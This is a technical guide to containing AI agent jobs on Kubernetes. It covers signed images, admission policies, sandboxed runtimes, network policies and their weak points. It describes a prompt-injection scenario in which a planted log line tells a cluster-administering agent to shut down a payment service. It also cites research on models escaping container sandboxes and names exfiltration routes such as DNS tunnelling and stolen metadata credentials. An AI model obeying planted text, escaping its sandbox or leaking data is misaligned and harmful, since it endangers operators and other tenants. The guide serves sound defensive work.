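Researchers submit agent jobs as Job objects. An operator might require every agent job to use an approved and signed image, run in a sandboxed runtime, have no access to the node's files or network, and set a time limit of at most two hours.

Kyverno checks the image's signature. When the organisation's build system produces an image, it computes a digest (a fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes) and signs it with a private key. Kyverno finds the signature in the registry and verifies it with the matching public key. It can also replace a version label such as "latest" in the request with the digest, so that nobody can swap the image between the check and the start of the pod.

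Two CEL expressions cover the runtime and the time limit, assuming the cluster's sandboxed runtime is named "gvisor":

```
has(object.spec.template.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
  object.spec.template.spec.runtimeClassName == "gvisor"

has(object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds) &&
  object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds <= 7200
```

Each expression first checks that the field exists, because otherwise a request could leave out the time limit and the job would run without one. The limit applies to the whole Job object, so the agent does not get another two hours each time Kubernetes retries a failed pod. A third policy blocks access to the node. It must check every kind of container in a pod, including those that run only during start-up, because a rule that covers only the main containers would miss a privileged container of another kind.

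Two researchers then submit these jobs:

| Requirement | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, signed image | Signed by the build system | Signed by the build system |
| Sandboxed runtime | None named | gvisor |
| No host access | Mounts a folder from the node | Uses its own temporary storage |
| Two hours at most | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Result | Refused | Admitted |

The first request has three faults, and the API server would refuse it for any one of them. If the operator also had a mutating policy that filled in "gvisor" whenever a request named no runtime, that policy would correct the first fault before the validating step, but the API server would still refuse the request for the other two.

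The operator must either apply equivalent rules to bare pods, Deployments and other objects that create pods, or withhold permission to create them. If a rule covers only pods, the API server will accept a Deployment that breaks it and then refuse the pods that the Deployment's controller tries to create. The researcher sees a Deployment that never starts and has to look through its events to find out why.

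### What admission cannot guarantee

Once the second job is running, its agent may download an unsigned program and run it for an hour. The earlier checks do not cover this program because the signature applies only to the image, and admission finished before the download. Bugwadia (2026) writes in *Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno* that admission control checks whether a spec looks right, but not whether the running workload does what the spec suggests. The runtime check compares only a name, so it gives no protection if someone has configured that name to point to an ordinary runtime.

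Exemptions weaken the rules over time. An operator may grant one to a monitoring tool that needs access to the node, or to a team with an urgent release whose image fails the signature check. In Kyverno, an exemption is an object called PolicyException. ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026) warns that a tenant's administrator with permission to create these objects could exempt the tenant's jobs from cluster-wide rules. The guide also lists as a risk policies left in audit-only mode, in which Kyverno reports violations without blocking them. An operator could make exemptions expire by using Kyverno's cleanup feature, which deletes objects on a schedule.

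Operators also have to decide what happens when a policy webhook does not respond. If the webhook is set to "Fail", the API server refuses every request the webhook should have checked. ControlPlane notes that a Kyverno outage could then stop the whole cluster from creating objects, including replacements for crashed pods. If it is set to "Ignore", those requests go through unchecked, which gives an attacker a reason to overload Kyverno and submit a forbidden job during the outage. Operators can vary the choice by job, for example by blocking new agent jobs during an outage while letting the customer-facing model servers restart. CEL policies in the API server need no outside service, and ControlPlane recommends them as an independent second layer.

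Someone with enough permissions can also delete the policies. The API server does not apply ordinary admission policies to changes in the policies themselves, because a faulty policy could otherwise block its own repair. Kubernetes (2026) introduced a remedy in version 1.36 and moved it to beta in version 1.37. The operator puts policies in files on the control plane's disks, and the API server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can remove these policies through the API, and they can forbid the deletion of other policies.

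According to the Kubernetes project, loading baseline policies from files on the API servers' disks guarantees that a cluster administrator cannot remove them. This is true only if the administrator has no access to those disks. In a managed service, the provider controls the disks, so a customer cannot use the feature unless the provider offers it. Each API server loads its own copy of the files, and Kubernetes does not synchronize the copies, so an operator with several API servers has to check that none is running an outdated policy.

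### Kyverno moves into the running pod

In August 2026 Nirmata announced Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno, an extension that applies rules after admission. It attaches small programs to the kernel of each node, using a Linux technique called eBPF. When a pod tries to start a program, open a file or make a network connection, the kernel checks the policy first. The operator can restrict connections by destination and by the protocol that the pod actually uses. The extension observes lookups of internet names but does not block them because, according to Bugwadia, blocking them can cause worse problems than the traffic it would stop.

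Bugwadia gives an example policy for an agent that should communicate only with an internal gateway to language models. The policy allows connections only to the gateway and the cluster's name service. It also stops the agent from opening four files that typically hold credentials, including its service account token. New policies start in monitor mode, in which the extension records what it would have blocked, so an operator can find mistakes before they interrupt work.

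The announcement contains no test results, and the policy format is still an alpha version. Like any monitor on the node, the extension is only as reliable as the node itself. Some sandboxes also handle file and program operations themselves, so the node's kernel may not see the operations the extension is supposed to check. Rules about which programs can run are weak for coding agents, because an agent that is allowed to run Python can do a great deal without starting any other program.

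Tetragon, an eBPF tool that predates Nirmata's, can also kill a process that opens a forbidden file. The main attraction of Nirmata's tool for existing Kyverno users is that they can write admission and runtime rules in the same language and read the results in the same kind of report.

### Agents that administer the cluster

Some organisations have begun to let AI agents run the cluster itself, including reading logs, diagnosing faults and restarting or resizing other people's jobs. These agents need more powerful permissions than a coding agent, and they read text that outsiders can influence. An attacker who controls one job could write a log line telling any agent that reads it to "free capacity" by shutting down the payment service. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

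In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a reference architecture for these agents. Its threat model includes attackers who plant text, malicious tool servers (programs through which the agent acts), harmful code that the agent writes as a result, and employees who use the agent to exceed their own authority. It also includes agents that cause damage by mistake. The central assumption is that a successful injection gives the attacker full control over what the agent does next. The architecture trusts the control plane, the nodes' kernels and the policy engines, so it offers little protection if one of them fails.

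The design has seven layers: identity, authorisation and admission, isolation, network control, tool mediation, protection of data and secrets, and detection while the agent runs. Human approval and spending limits apply across all of them. Tool mediation is the most important layer for permissions. The agent has no direct network route to the API server and holds no credentials for changing the cluster. It sends each action to a gateway, which checks the tool and its arguments and passes permitted actions to a tool server. When the agent acts for an employee, the tool server allows only what both the employee and the agent may do.

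In production, the agent can read data and propose changes for human review without prior approval. A direct change, such as restarting a service, needs a person's approval, which covers only that exact action and expires. Admission policies block deletions outright. Podala Narasimha also splits the work between two agents. One reads untrusted logs but cannot change anything, and the other plans actions but receives only the first agent's summaries.

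If the planted log line still persuades the planning agent to shut down the payment service, the gateway should refuse the request, because its policy forbids scaling any service to zero pods. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, a CEL policy in the API server should refuse the same request. But the sample version of that policy applies only to service accounts in the agents' namespace, and the request comes from a tool server with its own account in another namespace. The API server would therefore skip the policy unless the operator extended it to the tool servers, as the paper recommends in its description of the components.

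The rule is also narrow, since an agent could obey it and still cause an outage by cutting a service from 50 pods to one. Podala Narasimha accepts that policies cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise and leaves that judgment to human reviewers, who may tire of approving requests and stop reading them carefully.

The architecture is only a proposal. The paper works through four attacks in theory, but it reports no measurements and no attempt by a security team to break the design. It suggests useful experiments, such as switching off the upper layers one at a time to see whether the next layer stops an attack on its own. This would probably have exposed the gap in the sample policy.

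### When nobody can list what an agent needs

All of these controls depend on someone deciding in advance what a job may do. This is realistic for a model server, which does the same thing all day, but critics can reasonably object that it is unrealistic for an agent, which decides what it needs as it works. The agent will fail at legitimate tasks if the operator grants too little access, but if he grants everything it might need, a single prompt injection can misuse all of it. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) states that an agent on a personal computer typically inherits everything its user can access.

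The usual response is to grant permissions for one task at a time. The operator then needs to predict only what the current task requires, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gets access only to that task's resources, rather than everything the agent has ever used. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends running agents in separate Job objects and using Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, to give them narrow, short-lived credentials. It also recommends extending an agent's autonomy in four phases, starting with a "shadow mode".

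An agent that has to fix a bug might receive permission to change one code repository for an hour. If it then finds that the fault is in a library that another team maintains, it has to ask for a second credential, and a person or a program must decide whether the request makes sense. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could make the same request with an equally plausible reason. The operator can reduce the number of such requests by letting agents read more than they can change, but broad read access gives a hijacked agent more to leak.

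Short-lived credentials also don't prevent harm that takes seconds, such as deleting a dataset. To guard against it, the operator can list the few actions that no agent task should ever require, such as changing permissions or removing backups, and issue no credential that allows them. This doesn't require predicting what an agent will try to do.

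## Separating a running job from its machine

The node's kernel is the main limit on what a running pod's programs can do to the machine and to neighbouring pods. On most clusters, a small program called runc uses the kernel to set up limits and then starts the container's first process. An operator who wants stricter separation can replace runc with gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the job and the node, or with Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own virtual machine.

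### What confines an ordinary container

Linux has no single feature called a container. runc builds one from several kernel features that each limit something different.

Linux namespaces limit what is visible to a process. An agent that lists the running programs from inside its container finds only that container's programs, even if the node is running hundreds of others. (Kubernetes namespaces are unrelated and exist only in the cluster's stored state.) Control groups limit how much of the node's resources a process can use. The kernel kills a process in a container that exceeds its memory limit, and makes a container wait if it reaches its processor limit.

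Other features restrict a process's system calls, the requests it must make to the kernel to do things such as open a file or send data. Linux has more than 300 kinds. Capabilities, which the Baseline and Restricted levels limit, govern the requests that need an administrator's powers. Seccomp, a system-call filter, blocks some calls altogether. Container runtimes come with a standard filter that blocks several dozen calls ordinary programs rarely need, but Kubernetes uses it only if the pod's specification includes it or the operator has turned it on for the node.

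By default, the root user in a container is also the root user on the node, and only the other limits restrict what it can do. A user namespace, another type of Linux namespace, maps root in the container to an account with no special rights on the node, so a process that escapes the container can do less damage. Kubernetes has enabled support for user namespaces by default since version 1.33, released in 2025, but a pod gets one only if its specification requests it.

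### One kernel under every container

All of these limits are part of the kernel that the containers share. The published threat model for containerd, a widely used container runtime, names the node's kernel as the primary security boundary. Every job on the node makes its system calls to that kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. If a call triggers a flaw that lets the job alter the kernel's memory, the job may be able to remove all of its limits at once.

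Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw of this sort, which let an ordinary process corrupt the cache of file contents that programs on a node share. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists it among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. To fix a kernel flaw, an operator usually has to restart the node, which interrupts any training run on it.

The programs that set up containers can also have flaws, and they run with an administrator's powers. In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, and in November 2025 runc's maintainers fixed three flaws in it. All four were errors in how these programs prepare a container, and they could let a malicious container take control of its node.

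In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models on a public benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. The models could identify and exploit known weaknesses that the researchers had added to containers.

Sharing a kernel can also slow jobs down when nobody is attacking. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a program that repeatedly requested memory while seven others started at ten-minute intervals. In ordinary containers, the program slowed down as its neighbours started because they all waited for the same kernel locks. Control groups limit how much memory a container gets, but they do not stop containers from competing for these locks. gVisor had the same problem, but programs in Firecracker virtual machines did not slow down over time.

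### One system call in gVisor

When an agent's Python program opens a file in an ordinary container, the processor switches from the program to the node's kernel, which checks the system-call filter and the file's permissions before opening the file.

gVisor intercepts the call before the node's kernel can act on it, and hands it to the Sentry, a program that reimplements much of Linux. The Sentry looks up the file in its own record of the container's file system. If the file is stored on the node, the Sentry asks the Gofer, a separate process with access to the container's files. The Gofer has the node's kernel open the file and passes it to the Sentry, which gives the Python program a number to refer to it by. Newer versions of gVisor usually skip this exchange, because it is slow, and let the Sentry open files itself within folders that the Gofer has already opened.

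The Sentry handles many system calls itself. For example, it can look up a program's process number without involving the node's kernel. It still needs that kernel for memory, processor time and stored data, but a strict filter limits the calls it can make. An intruder would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a kernel flaw that can be reached through the few calls the filter allows.

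### One system call in a virtual machine

Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod, with its own Linux kernel (the guest kernel). When the Python program opens results.csv, the guest kernel checks the permissions and opens the file, much as the node's kernel would. If the file's contents are already in the virtual machine's memory, the node is not involved. Otherwise the guest kernel sends a request to a helper program on the node, and the helper fetches the data through the node's kernel.

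Even if the job takes over the guest kernel, the processor's virtualisation features still block it from memory that belongs to the node or to other pods. To get further, the job would need to exploit a flaw in the interface between the virtual machine and the node, which is much narrower than the full set of system calls. A microVM (micro virtual machine) narrows this interface further by omitting most of the emulated hardware of a desktop virtual machine, such as a display. Kata can use Firecracker, which Amazon developed to run microVMs.

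*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because the node's kernel still handles some of gVisor's calls. This is a reasonable inference from the two designs, but the difference is one of degree. Kata and Firecracker usually depend on the node's kernel too, because they use KVM, a part of Linux that lets it run virtual machines.

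The virtual machine does not separate the programs inside it from each other. On Kata, a monitoring sidecar shares a guest kernel with the job it monitors. *Tide* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on hosted agent platforms, where each agent's microVM contains both the harness (the program that calls the model and carries out its requests) and the processes the harness starts. If code written by the agent takes over the guest kernel, it can therefore take over the harness too.

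### What the separation costs

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) compared several runtimes on one physical machine. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but their tests cover all the main options. The figures below are averages of five runs, with the container image already downloaded. Docker, which uses runc, represents ordinary containers.

| Runtime | Start time (milliseconds) | Processor speed (test events per second) |
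|---|---|---|
| Docker | 572 | 368 |
| gVisor | 684 | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2,422 | 184 |

A job that mostly calculates runs at nearly full speed once it has started, except on Firecracker. Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's slower speed to the software that connected it to the container tools. That software probably used the four assigned processors inefficiently.

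gVisor is slow at handling system calls. It was the slowest of the runtimes at creating processes. A web server in gVisor took 220 milliseconds to complete a 10,000-request test, compared with 15 milliseconds in Docker. Kata came close to Docker on that test. But when Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, which involves many different system calls, Kata was also much slower than Docker. An operator should therefore test the actual job before choosing a runtime.

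gVisor would barely slow many agents, because they spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. A coding agent that compiles large programs would lose more time.

Memory overhead matters when an operator runs thousands of mostly idle agents. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that it added less than 5 megabytes per virtual machine, excluding the memory used by the guest kernel. An example in the Kubernetes documentation sets aside 120 megabytes for each Kata pod. This is a sample setting, not a measurement, but at that rate 1,000 agents in separate pods would need about 120 gigabytes before running any of their own code.

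Stronger separation also makes a job harder to monitor from the node. A Kata pod looks like one large process to a monitor in the node's kernel. The operator can put a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an intruder who takes over the guest kernel can tamper with it. In Edera's design, a small process in each virtual machine reports to a program outside, which shuts down the virtual machine if the reports stop. The outside program also handles all of the virtual machine's network traffic, so an intruder inside can't hide that traffic from it.

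### How Kubernetes selects a runtime

An administrator installs gVisor or Kata on some or all nodes and creates a RuntimeClass object, which links a name such as "gvisor" to a setting in the nodes' container runtime. A researcher puts the name in her pod's specification. The kubelet passes the setting to the container runtime, which starts gVisor instead of runc. If only some nodes have gVisor, the RuntimeClass can restrict the pod to those nodes. It can also specify how much extra memory the runtime needs, so the scheduler doesn't put too many pods on a node.

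If a pod names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist, the pod doesn't run, rather than falling back on an ordinary container. A pod that names no class gets the node's default runtime, usually runc, which is why the admission rule for agent jobs in the previous section had to check that the field was present. An operator can detect a class that points to the wrong runtime by starting a test pod and checking the kernel version it reports, which in gVisor or Kata normally differs from the node's.

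A job in a stricter runtime still needs the other limits. A hardening guide from Kubernetes removes all capabilities and forbids privileged containers even for pods that run in gVisor.

### Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox manages an agent's long-lived workspace, which a RuntimeClass does not do. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox as an official Kubernetes subproject. Despite its name, it does not isolate anything itself. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata.

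The central object, a Sandbox, represents one pod with a fixed network name and, optionally, storage that outlasts the pod. A typical deployment uses three further objects:

1. A platform administrator writes a SandboxTemplate, which specifies the image, the resources and the runtime.
2. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes running that were made from the template, for instance 20.
3. When an agent needs a workspace, its application creates a SandboxClaim. A controller assigns one of the waiting sandboxes to the claim and starts another to refill the pool.

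A claim that adds its own settings or storage has to wait for a new pod, because the waiting pods don't have them. By Google's own figures, its managed version can assign 300 sandboxes a second in one cluster, and 90% of assignments take 200 milliseconds or less (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*).

The template also gives an overseer a single place to set safe defaults. Pods made from it get no service account token unless the template requests one, and the controller can apply network rules (covered in the next section) to them. But according to Kubernetes, changes to a template do not affect sandboxes that agents have already claimed. If an operator discovers a weakness in runc and changes the template to Kata, the agents already at work stay on runc until someone replaces their sandboxes. Unclaimed sandboxes in the pool may also stay on runc,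 depending on a setting.

### Suspending and resuming an agent

An operator can suspend an idle sandbox to save resources. The controller ends the pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its storage volumes. When the operator resumes the sandbox, the controller creates a new pod and reattaches the volumes. The agent gets its stored files back but loses whatever was in memory, including any running programs.

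Suspending a suspicious agent is useful in an investigation because it stops the agent's pod but keeps the files on its volumes. Deleting the Sandbox object would normally delete those volumes too. However, suspension also keeps any harmful files on the volumes, and running programs and encryption keys held only in memory are lost. An operator can also set an expiry time for a sandbox, when the controller by default removes the pod and keeps the volumes. If no time is set, the sandbox never expires.

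Kubernetes' *Snapshots* describes a way to save memory as well, though only for gVisor sandboxes on Google's service. The operator freezes a sandbox and later restores it with its programs still running. A snapshot taken before suspension could preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear, but restoring it would also restart an intruder's program. Operators can also start a pool of sandboxes from one snapshot, which they should check carefully because every sandbox would inherit anything harmful in it.

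### How mature Agent Sandbox is

The project has reached version 1.0.2, but its object format is still labelled beta. Kubernetes' *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide* explains that version 1.0.0 removed the earlier alpha format and that users of older releases have to convert their stored objects before upgrading. Google made its managed version of the project generally available in May 2026.

In July 2026 Red Hat described its own build of Agent Sandbox for OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. Red Hat released the build as a Technology Preview, which customers can try but the company does not fully support in production. The build could not yet suspend and resume sandboxes. An administrator can switch a template to Kata by changing one field, without changing how developers use sandboxes. Red Hat warns that without Kata, an agent still runs directly on the node's kernel. The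 company recommends Kata for any workload that runs code written by AI, and considers ordinary containers sufficient for workloads with read-only interfaces and narrow access.

Google has also started Agent Substrate, a project for agents that make very large numbers of short tool calls. It moves agents on and off running machines through a smaller control plane, because the standard one could not handle the volume. If these moves don't go through the API server, they won't appear in its audit log, and an overseer will need a separate record of which agent ran where.

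### Why GPUs complicate isolation

A job controls a GPU through a driver, a large piece of software that normally runs inside the node's kernel. Most of the job's requests to the driver use one system call, which carries many commands. A filter that allows this call for one command therefore usually allows it for all of them, and any flaw in the driver could expose the whole node.

gVisor can run GPU jobs, but it forwards the commands it supports to the driver in the node's kernel. This reduces the number of commands a job can send without removing the driver from the path. gVisor's developers also have to add support for new driver versions, so an operator may have to wait before upgrading.

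Kata can use device passthrough, in which the node gives a GPU to a virtual machine and the guest kernel runs the driver. The processor restricts the GPU to that virtual machine's memory. If the job exploits a flaw in the driver, it takes over the guest kernel and not the node's. Pods in different virtual machines cannot share the GPU by time slicing, but some GPUs have hardware partitions that an operator can assign to different virtual machines. Passthrough also gives the job more direct access to the GPU and its firmware, so the operator has to reset the GPU before giving it to another tenant.

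Earlier users can also leave data in a GPU's memory. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits reported that on some GPUs from Apple, AMD and other makers, one program could read data left by another, including parts of a chatbot's answers. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. Kubernetes does not clear a GPU's memory between pods, so tenants depend on the driver or the operator to do it.

Giving each tenant a separate GPU does not fully isolate tenants from each other either. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that a program on one GPU could detect the memory activity of a job on another GPU in the same machine by measuring small delays in the memory that both used. Running the program in a container did not prevent this. The leak depended on the two GPUs sharing a memory controller, which manages access to memory.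 The other job's activity added 336 nanoseconds to a typical delay of 845 when the GPUs shared a controller, and only 0.3 when they did not. The paper therefore recommends giving tenants who don't trust each other separate memory controllers. Giving each tenant whole nodes is simpler but more expensive.

### Separate kernels or hardened containers

Supporters of separate kernels argue that a node's kernel has too many flaws to be the only barrier between an agent and other tenants. Superuser, a site run by the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, quotes one as saying "If it's shared, it's vulnerable". Moore and Zenla examined seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that allowed escapes from containers, and concluded that Edera's virtual machines would have stopped all seven. This is good evidence that a separate kernel blocks many known attacks, but weak evidence about the total risk, because they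 left out flaws specific to virtual machines.

The main argument for hardened containers is their lower overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool that uses features of the shared kernel to confine agent code and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. It argues that containers and microVMs are out of proportion for a Python task that lasts 50 milliseconds. Moore and Zenla's figures support this for tasks that each need a new sandbox. gVisor took 113 milliseconds longer to start than Docker, more than twice the length of the 50-millisecond task, and Kata took 1.3 seconds longer, about 27 times its length. A warm pool removes most of the wait, but the sandboxes in it still take up memory.

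gVisor and Kata also have compatibility problems. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor does not implement every system call, so some programs that work in Docker fail in it. Kata usually needs virtualisation features that many rented cloud machines, being virtual machines themselves, do not offer. Moore and Zenla put the price of the cheapest physical machine on Amazon's cloud at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual one. Marchand and colleagues report that much open-source agent software still uses ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility, while large inference providers typically use gVisor or microVMs.

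An operator can combine the two approaches by giving each agent one microVM for its whole session and confining each short task inside it with a tool like Sandlock. The virtual machine then starts only once for hundreds of tasks. An organisation can reasonably use hardened containers for training code that its own engineers have reviewed, particularly on nodes that it doesn't share with outsiders. The case for a separate kernel is much stronger when an agent writes code as it works and nobody reviews it. Hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore already use microVMs, and a later section covers OpenAI's move to them.

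Virtual machines also differ in how well they contain a job. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after an experiment with a specialised OpenAI model, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled at hacking. The tester blamed the number of features an attacker could exploit, including the display. MicroVMs leave out many of these features, so the result may not apply to them, but an operator still has to patch them and avoid adding devices the job doesn't need.

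None of these runtimes stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. If an operator gives an agent a password for a customer database and a connection to the internet, the agent can send the data to an outsider without leaving its virtual machine.

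## Controlling a job's network connections

On a new Kubernetes cluster, even a sandboxed job can usually send data to any network address. According to AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, Kubernetes does not by default restrict connections between pods, or between pods and other networks. Namespaces do not restrict them either, so a coding agent in one team's namespace can connect to another team's database, and the database's password check may be the data's only protection.

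### How a NetworkPolicy works

A NetworkPolicy lists the permitted connections for a group of pods in one namespace. It selects the pods by their labels, short tags such as "role: coding-agent". Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that the rules for outgoing traffic (egress) are separate from those for incoming traffic (ingress). If no egress policy selects a pod, the pod may connect to anything. If any egress policy selects it, the pod may open only the connections that at least one such policy allows. Ingress works the same way. For one pod to connect to another, the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must both allow it.

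As in RBAC, rules can only add permissions. A tenant who can create policies in his own namespace can therefore add one that allows all traffic and undo the operator's restrictions there. Labels are another weak point, because whoever creates a pod normally chooses its labels, which determine which policies apply to it.

The network plugin enforces the policies. If the plugin doesn't support them, the API server still accepts and stores each policy, but nothing changes on the network. An operator should therefore test a new policy by attempting a connection that it forbids. Policies should also be in place before the first job starts, because a pod that starts while the plugin is still processing a policy may run unprotected for a while, and the API doesn't show when the plugin has finished. Plugins also differ in whether a new policy cuts connections that are already open, so applying one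 to a suspect pod may not fully isolate it.

### One package mirror and nothing else

Suppose coding agents run in a namespace called "agents" and need to install Python packages. The operator has set up a package mirror, a server inside the cluster that supplies copies of public packages. He first creates a policy that selects every pod in the namespace and lists no permitted connections, which blocks both directions. This also blocks DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses, so the agents could not even look up the mirror. A second policy allows DNS and the mirror:

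```
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: coding-agent}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages}
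      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: mirror}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

When an agent installs a package, its pod looks up the mirror's address through the cluster's DNS server and then connects to the mirror on port 443. The mirror's replies need no separate rule. If the agent tries to reach another tenant's database or an outside website, the network plugin blocks the connection.

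A small mistake in such a file can greatly widen the agents' access. In the last rule, the two selectors belong to one list item, so a destination must match both. A stray dash before the second "podSelector" would split them into two items. The agents could then reach every pod in the "packages" namespace and any pod in their own namespace labeled "app: mirror".

Even with both policies in place, an agent's pod can still reach:

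- the DNS server and the mirror;
- the other containers in its own pod;
- programs that accept connections on its own node, because NetworkPolicy always allows traffic between a pod and its node;
- possibly other machines through protocols such as ICMP, which the "ping" command uses, because Kubernetes guarantees the block only for TCP, UDP and SCTP.

The DNS server normally forwards questions about outside names to servers on the internet. A job can therefore send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up, a technique called DNS tunnelling. Some plugins can restrict which names a pod may look up, but operators do not always use this feature. The DNS rule in Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agents permits lookups of every name.

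The policies may also not apply to pods that use the node's network. Most plugins treat traffic from such a pod as traffic from the node and ignore policies that select the pod. The Baseline level of the Pod Security Standards forbids these pods, so an operator who relies on NetworkPolicy should enforce at least that level.

### Rules for the whole cluster

An operator with 50 tenants would have to put the blocking policy in 50 namespaces and stop each tenant from loosening it. A newer object, ClusterNetworkPolicy, covers the whole cluster and can deny traffic as well as allow it. *API update for v1alpha2* (Kubernetes Network Policy API, 2025) describes two tiers. The plugin applies rules in the Admin tier before any NetworkPolicy, so a tenant's own policies cannot override them. Rules in the Baseline tier apply only where no NetworkPolicy covers the traffic, so they suit defaults that tenants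 may change. An Admin rule can also leave a decision to the tenants.

The object is still in alpha. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, lists three projects that support it and expects a beta version around the KubeCon North America conference in 2026. Until then, many operators will depend on their plugin's own format. Cilium, a widely used plugin, already has deny rules that override any permission.

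### Rules by domain name

NetworkPolicy identifies outside destinations by IP address, which is awkward for a service whose addresses change. Cilium lets an operator write a domain name instead. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, a proxy on the node intercepts the pod's DNS requests. When the pod looks up a permitted name, the proxy reads the addresses in the answer and Cilium allows connections to them.

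The resulting rule still works by address, so if two websites share an address at a hosting company, permission to reach one may let a job reach the other. A malicious DNS server could also defeat the rule by returning an attacker's address for a permitted name. A domain rule does not distinguish downloads from uploads, so an agent allowed to fetch code from a public code-hosting site may also be able to publish data there. To prevent that, the operator needs a proxy that decrypts and inspects the requests.

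Podala Narasimha finds that Microsoft's and Google's managed services offer domain rules, with limits. Microsoft warns of slower performance above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, and Google allows at most 50 addresses per name. The standard network plugin on Amazon's service has no domain rules, so customers there have to add Cilium or send traffic through a proxy.

### Service meshes and egress gateways

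A service mesh is a set of proxies that carry traffic between pods and verify the identity of the pod at each end. In Istio, an open-source mesh, the proxies use certificates tied to the pods' service accounts. A database can then, for example, accept connections only from the billing service's account, whatever address they come from. By default, Istio also accepts connections without certificates, so the operator has to turn on strict checking to reject them.

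A service mesh protects the pod that receives a connection better than it restrains the pod that opens one. According to Istio's *Security Model*, Istio does not guarantee that outgoing traffic passes through its proxy. Istio can run the proxy as a sidecar in the job's pod, where a compromised job can tamper with it or steal its private key. Its other design, ambient mode, puts a shared proxy on each node, outside the pod.

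An egress gateway is a proxy through which traffic leaves the mesh, so an operator can monitor it and apply rules in one place. But Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio cannot securely force all outgoing traffic through the gateway. A job can bypass the gateway and connect directly unless something else blocks it. Red Hat's *Directing outbound traffic through a gateway* describes the usual remedy of running the gateway on dedicated nodes that can reach outside services and using network policies to stop the other nodes from reaching them.

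A firewall outside the cluster can enforce the same restriction independently of the network plugin. It can often identify only the node that sent the traffic, not the pod, so its rules are coarser. Operators can still apply stricter rules to agent jobs by running those jobs on a separate group of nodes.

### The cloud metadata service

On the major clouds, a virtual machine can query a metadata service for information about itself, usually at the fixed address 169.254.169.254. The responses may include temporary credentials for the node's cloud identity. A pod that obtains them can use the node's permissions in the cloud account, which might include reading other tenants' storage.

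In the mirror example, the first policy should block the metadata service because no rule allows its address. On some platforms, however, a program on the node answers requests to the service, and NetworkPolicy does not block traffic from a pod to its own node, so the operator should test the block from inside a pod.

If a job needs general internet access, the operator can allow all addresses except 169.254.169.254, which belongs to the cloud metadata service. However, the exception applies only to the rule that contains it, so a second policy that allows the address restores access. A deny rule in Cilium or in the Admin tier avoids this problem. Some clouds also have a virtual machine setting that keeps ordinary pods from using the metadata service.

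### What a compromised node can change

Most of these controls run on the same node as the job. Cilium's *Threat Model* concludes that a compromised pod without special privileges cannot tamper with Cilium itself. But an intruder with root access to the node can switch off all of Cilium's enforcement and monitoring there. The intruder can also send traffic that appears to come from any pod in the cluster, which may get past rules on other nodes that identify senders by their labels.

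Certificates protect better against this kind of impersonation. An intruder who controls a node can steal the Istio certificates of the pods on that node but cannot request certificates for service accounts that have no pod there. A database that requires certificates can therefore reject a forged sender that an ingress rule would admit.

| Control | What root on the job's node can do | What it cannot do by itself |
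|---|---|---|
| NetworkPolicy and domain rules | Switch them off on that node | Switch them off on other nodes |
| Service mesh | Use the identities of pods on that node | Obtain identities found only on other nodes |
| Egress gateway on another node | Imitate a pod that may use the gateway | Change the gateway's rules |
| Metadata block | Query the metadata service as the node | Give the node's cloud identity more permissions |
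| Firewall outside the cluster | Use any destination open to the node | Change the firewall's rules |

The last column assumes that the node holds no credentials for changing these controls, which is not always true. Every node that runs Cilium holds Cilium's credentials for the API server, and anyone who gains permission to delete network policies through that server can remove them for the whole cluster. The node's cloud identity should also have no permission to edit the firewall.

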